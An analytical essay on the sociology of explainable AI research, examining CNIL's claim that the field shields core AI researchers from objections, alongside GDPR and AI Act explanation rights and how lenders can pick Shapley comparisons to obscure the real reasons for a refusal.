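In *The field of explainable AI*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2024) of CNIL, the French data protection authority, study who publishes on explainable AI and why. They sorted more than 12,000 papers and analysed the content of a varied sample. They classify methods by the calculation used, what is analysed, and what is supposed to make the explanation right. Two methods can answer the question "why?" in different senses. For example, a LIME explanation is right if its formula matches the model's scores, whereas the explanations in DARPA's chest-image project were right if doctors learned to predict the system's answers.

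By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 16,000 publications from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, report that terms such as "explainable AI" suddenly became common from 2016 and gradually replaced the older "interpretability". They link the change to the DARPA program. In the most cited papers, authors soon added that they wanted to make AI systems acceptable to users and to address concerns about fairness. From 2017 they also cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

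Nearly 60% of the 100 most cited explainable AI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field. Many came from other parts of computer science or from areas such as medicine, which produces more explainable AI research than any discipline except computer science. Only 10 of the 100 most cited authors in AI appear in the collection of explainable AI publications, and only one is an author of any of the 100 most cited publications in it.

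The field also produces at least five times as many surveys, relative to its size, as comparable topics in computer science. Each survey proposes a way to classify the methods, and the classifications compete. Berkouk and colleagues think these surveys mainly help outsiders, such as companies and regulators, find their way around the field. They also contrast the field with research on algorithmic fairness, where proofs that certain goals are impossible changed which questions people asked. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular explanation methods can do no better than guessing, but this proof seems to have had much less effect.

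Berkouk and colleagues conclude from these findings that explainable AI may shield the researchers at the centre of AI from objections. Those researchers improve the performance of models, while a separate and less prestigious group deals with the objections. For example, a hospital board might complain that nobody can say why a network rates a patient as high-risk. If the supplier adds a chart of SHAP values and the board is satisfied, the people who built the network never have to answer the complaint. Berkouk and colleagues stress that they are describing a collective effect that nobody planned, not anyone's motive, and they write as though the effect still needs confirming.

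### Other readings of the same numbers

It does need confirming, because these figures show where authors came from and what they published, but not whether anyone stopped objecting. Each finding also has a more ordinary explanation.

Part of the growth probably comes from a change of name. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) found that the field's terminology is much more recent than the research itself, and that common definitions of the field often include papers that never use the label. It also dates the largest bursts of growth outside computer science to 2016, 2018 and 2021. The GDPR took effect in 2018, which fits the idea of outside demand, but the match is weak evidence because so much else happened in AI in those years.

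The figure of 60% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Few researchers had worked on deep learning before 2012, so an established scientist who took up any new topic in 2016 was unlikely to have published on deep learning by then. Some of the newcomers also knew a good deal about explanation. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* attributes about a third of the contributions it examined to researchers in fuzzy logic. In fuzzy logic a statement can be partly true, so "the patient has a fever" might be true to a degree of 0.7. Fuzzy logic programs also often use rules that people can read. These researchers were outsiders to deep learning, but they brought the problem of explanation with them from the symbolic tradition. Outside money may explain why they returned to this problem under a new name, but the problem existed before the money arrived.

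A fast-growing literature needs more surveys. Shrinivasa et al. (2026) write that explainable AI has grown so much that ordinary reviews are becoming less effective at showing how its authors and fields connect. Comparing explainable AI with topics that grew equally fast would show how much of the fivefold difference remains after accounting for growth. Dependence on outsiders may not be unique to explainable AI either. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025), in *The benefits of being between (many) fields*, ask what makes the notion of AI so adaptable that climate scientists, ethicists and lawyers can all use it to attract resources. If AI research as a whole lies between many fields, it is less surprising that explainable AI does too.

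The absence of famous AI researchers could simply be due to specialisation. In *Le champ de l'Explainable AI*, the slides of a talk in Nantes, Berkouk (2022) considered both this explanation and a more critical one. He took the idea of specialisation from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who argued that a discipline splits over a distinction and each half then splits over the same distinction. On this account, AI researchers divided into those who wanted to understand intelligence and those who wanted working systems, and the neural network researchers later divided in much the same way.

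Berkouk's other hypothesis was economic interest combined with "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see a problem as the industry does, without bribes or threats. A regulator who thinks of opacity as a technical fault will ask for an explanation tool, which a company can supply, and may never ask whether the company should be using the system. As evidence of the economic interest, Berkouk cited a 2021 survey by IBM, itself a seller of AI, in which 90% of companies using neural networks said that being able to explain a result was critical. The later shield thesis combines the two hypotheses. They are compatible, since specialisation could protect the centre of AI from criticism regardless of what caused the specialisation. But this protective effect need not be the reason the field exists.

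The CNIL team also remarked in 2024 that this literature had produced almost no controversy. That would fit the shield thesis, because researchers who satisfy different customers have little reason to argue. It would equally fit a field of separate communities that seldom read each other, which is how *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* describes it. The remark may be true of the average paper among 12,000, but there have been some prominent disputes. Rudin told researchers to stop explaining black boxes, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps barely depended on what a network had learned. Berkouk and colleagues themselves mention critics inside the field in their 2025 article.

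### Red and blue explanations

Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Explain to Question not to Justify* that explainable AI is in crisis because two groups of researchers have incompatible goals. One group, BLUE, makes explanations for the people who use a system or are subject to its decisions, such as bank customers and patients. These explanations have to be simple, and their purpose is trust, fairness or legal compliance. The other group, RED, makes explanations for the developers who build and test models. These can be complicated, but they have to be faithful to the model and help developers find its faults. The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses.

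Many of the field's disputes depend on who an explanation is for. Reviewers often insist that a new method be tested on users, as Miller recommended. Biecek and Samek object that this makes no sense for a debugging tool that users will never see, and that it can keep advanced methods from being published. They also criticise scoring an explanation by how well it matches a doctor's outline of a tumour. If the model relied on other parts of the image, an accurate explanation will not match the outline and will score badly, even though it has exposed a faulty model.

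Biecek and Samek go too far, however, when they call the idea of a "true explanation" an illusion. They can reasonably say that a complicated model needs several explanations, each covering a different aspect of its behaviour, but developers still have to know whether each one is accurate. Biecek and Samek themselves want RED explanations to be faithful.

Their distinction narrows the shield thesis considerably. BLUE explanations go to the people whose objections a company might want to quiet, whereas a developer who uses a RED explanation to find a fault has more work to do. Biecek and Samek report that recent surveys mostly discuss BLUE goals, which supports the CNIL team's view that surveys are written for outsiders. But their evidence is a small group of highly cited reviews from about one year, and they wanted to promote RED research. A method can also belong to both sides. They treat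 the LIME paper, with its misclassified husky, as a model of RED work, yet its title is about why anyone should trust a prediction, which is a BLUE concern.

### Two communities with one subject

Researchers with almost the same aim are also divided. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language, developed their own interpretability methods mostly unaware of mechanistic interpretability. When the two groups met, many NLP researchers complained that the mechanistic interpretability researchers were "rediscovering" methods that NLP had already refined. The newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave.

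Probing is one of the older methods. Researchers train a small classifier on a network's internal activity to find out whether that activity contains a piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun. People now often call probing mechanistic, although it existed long before the label.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it makes a claim about causes. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies. If a probe found the concept "Texas" in a model's activity after a question about Dallas, that would be mechanistic only in the broad sense, because the model might not use the information. Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" and got "Sacramento", which satisfies the narrow sense too. The other two uses are cultural and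 refer either to the movement that adopted the name or to interpretability research as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion over the word to a divide between communities, and explain why many NLP researchers have come to accept its use for the whole field.

This history fits poorly with the shield thesis for two reasons. First, the groups argued about who had discovered what and whose methods gave more insight, as scientists usually do when they have a problem of their own. Second, mechanistic interpretability developed inside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, close to the people who build the models. Counting only work that uses the phrase "explainable AI" could miss much of this research and so exaggerate how far explanation is from the centre of AI. Companies can still benefit from reassurance, whatever the research is called.

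### What European law requires

The law is the clearest example of an outside demand for explanations. When decisions are automated, Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions because a contract requires them or the person has consented, the person can ask for a human to step in and contest the result.

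Lawyers and computer scientists soon disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation created a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that it effectively would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. The only passage that mentions an explanation of a particular decision is Recital 71, which is in the preamble and is not binding by itself. As Wachter and her colleagues read the regulation, a bank had to tell customers in general terms how its system worked, for instance that it considered income and debts, but did not have to tell a particular customer why it had refused her a loan.

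The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, reports that the contract would have cost her just €10 a month and that her credit score was good. She therefore had reason to doubt the assessment. The issues listed at the start of the judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), include how to verify that the information a company provides is accurate.

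The Court decided that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made. The explanation must allow her "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not hand over the algorithm. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses the claim, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains.

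Article 15 itself thus gave the customer much of what Goodman and Flaxman had predicted. The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might instead tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. A printout of a neural network's arithmetic clearly fails this standard, and so might a complete trace of a large expert system. The ruling imposes the kind of duty to explain that Hinton had opposed in 2018, though it does not ban black boxes.

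French law goes further for public authorities, whose explanations must be "in detail and in an intelligible form", as Berkouk and colleagues quote it.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in hiring. A person can ask for an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain clearly what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. It could do much of this without explaining how the model works internally.

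It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 seems to have applied since then. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted that July, postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. These include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the amendment does not appear to have postponed it. But a company could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that the right therefore does not apply to any system before then.

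### When the explainer is an opponent

Under both laws, the explanation comes from an organisation with an interest in defending the decision. Sebastian Bordt, Ulrike von Luxburg and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes. The organisation wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest, and the explanation methods leave it enough freedom to have both.

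An invented lender shows how. It calculates

score = 2 × income − 5 × default rate

and refuses anyone with a score below 0. Income is in thousands of euros, and the default rate is the percentage of borrowers in the applicant's neighbourhood who fail to repay. A man with an income of €20,000 from a neighbourhood with a rate of 12% scores 40 − 60 = −20, so the lender refuses him.

For a formula as simple as this, the Shapley value of each input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average of a comparison group. The lender chooses the group:

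| Comparison group | Average income | Average default rate | Share of income | Share of neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | €40,000 | 8% | −40 | −20 |
| Accepted customers with similar incomes | €22,000 | 4% | −4 | −40 |

The man seems to have been refused mainly because of his income when he is compared with all customers, but almost entirely because of where he lives when he is compared with accepted customers who earn about as much as he does. Both calculations are correct, so a lender that would rather not discuss neighbourhoods can give him the explanation based on income.

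The kind of explanation the Court suggested has the same weakness. The lender can truthfully tell the man that it would have accepted him with an income of €30,000. It would also have accepted him if he had lived in a neighbourhood with a default rate of 8%, but it does not have to mention this. He cannot dispute what he was told, because it is true, and he may never learn that he had grounds to complain of discrimination.

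Bordt and colleagues give two reasons for this freedom. First, no single explanation is the correct one, even within an algorithm's limited picture of the world. Second, that picture limits what an explanation can include. If the man's income was low only because he had been on parental leave, and the lender's data have no column for leave, no method can include that reason, though a loan officer could have heard it from him.

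The lender here uses an ordinary formula and a standard method, whereas Slack and colleagues needed a specially built classifier to fool LIME and SHAP. Bordt and colleagues argue that, even without trying to deceive a particular method, a company can end up with explanations that nobody can contest. A developer looking for faults in her own model, by contrast, has no reason to pick the comparison that hides them.

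A regulator could remove some of the freedom by prescribing the method and the comparison group in advance. Publishing the formula, as Rudin would prefer, would help the man more, because he could see how much weight his neighbourhood carried. If the formula is a trade secret or the model is a neural network, he needs someone to ask the questions that the lender avoided. The Court's procedure for trade secrets gives an authority the chance to do this. It could change the neighbourhood and keep everything else the same, or compare the lender's decisions across neighbourhoods, as Norvig proposed for race.

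A company could use an explanation that people can't contest to turn away an actual complaint. This would also give the shield thesis a mechanism, which publication counts can't supply. The argument doesn't establish how often companies use explanations this way.

### Evidence that would decide the question

Researchers could easily collect some of the missing evidence by repeating the count of authors for other fields that took up deep learning at the same time, such as medical imaging or machine translation. If about 60% of the leading authors in those fields had also published nothing on deep learning before, the figure for explainable AI would mean little.

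They could also check whether papers stopped using methods that had tested badly. Guided backpropagation did poorly in the 2018 tests and Grad-CAM did well, so a field that corrects itself should have switched to Grad-CAM, except for uses where later work defended guided backpropagation. If papers kept using guided backpropagation at the same rate, especially papers written for hospitals or regulators, demand would be the better explanation.

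Legal duties take effect on known dates in particular countries, so they offer a way to test whether outside demand drives the field. If it does, research on explanations for customers and patients should have grown faster in the EU than elsewhere after 2018, and again after the 2025 ruling, while research on tools for developers should have changed much less. Similar growth everywhere would suggest that the spread of neural networks mattered more than the law.

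Testing the shield thesis requires evidence about objections. Regulators and hospitals keep records of what they asked suppliers, what the suppliers answered and whether the purchase or approval went ahead. CNIL is well placed to examine these records, but it also takes part in these disputes, so outsiders should check its results. Researchers could look for cases in which an explanation ended an objection, then test whether the explanation was faithful. They could also give officials the same file on a faulty lending system with an accurate explanation, a sham one or none. If the sham explanation led to as many approvals as the accurate one, and both led to more than no explanation, explanations would be shielding the system regardless of their accuracy.
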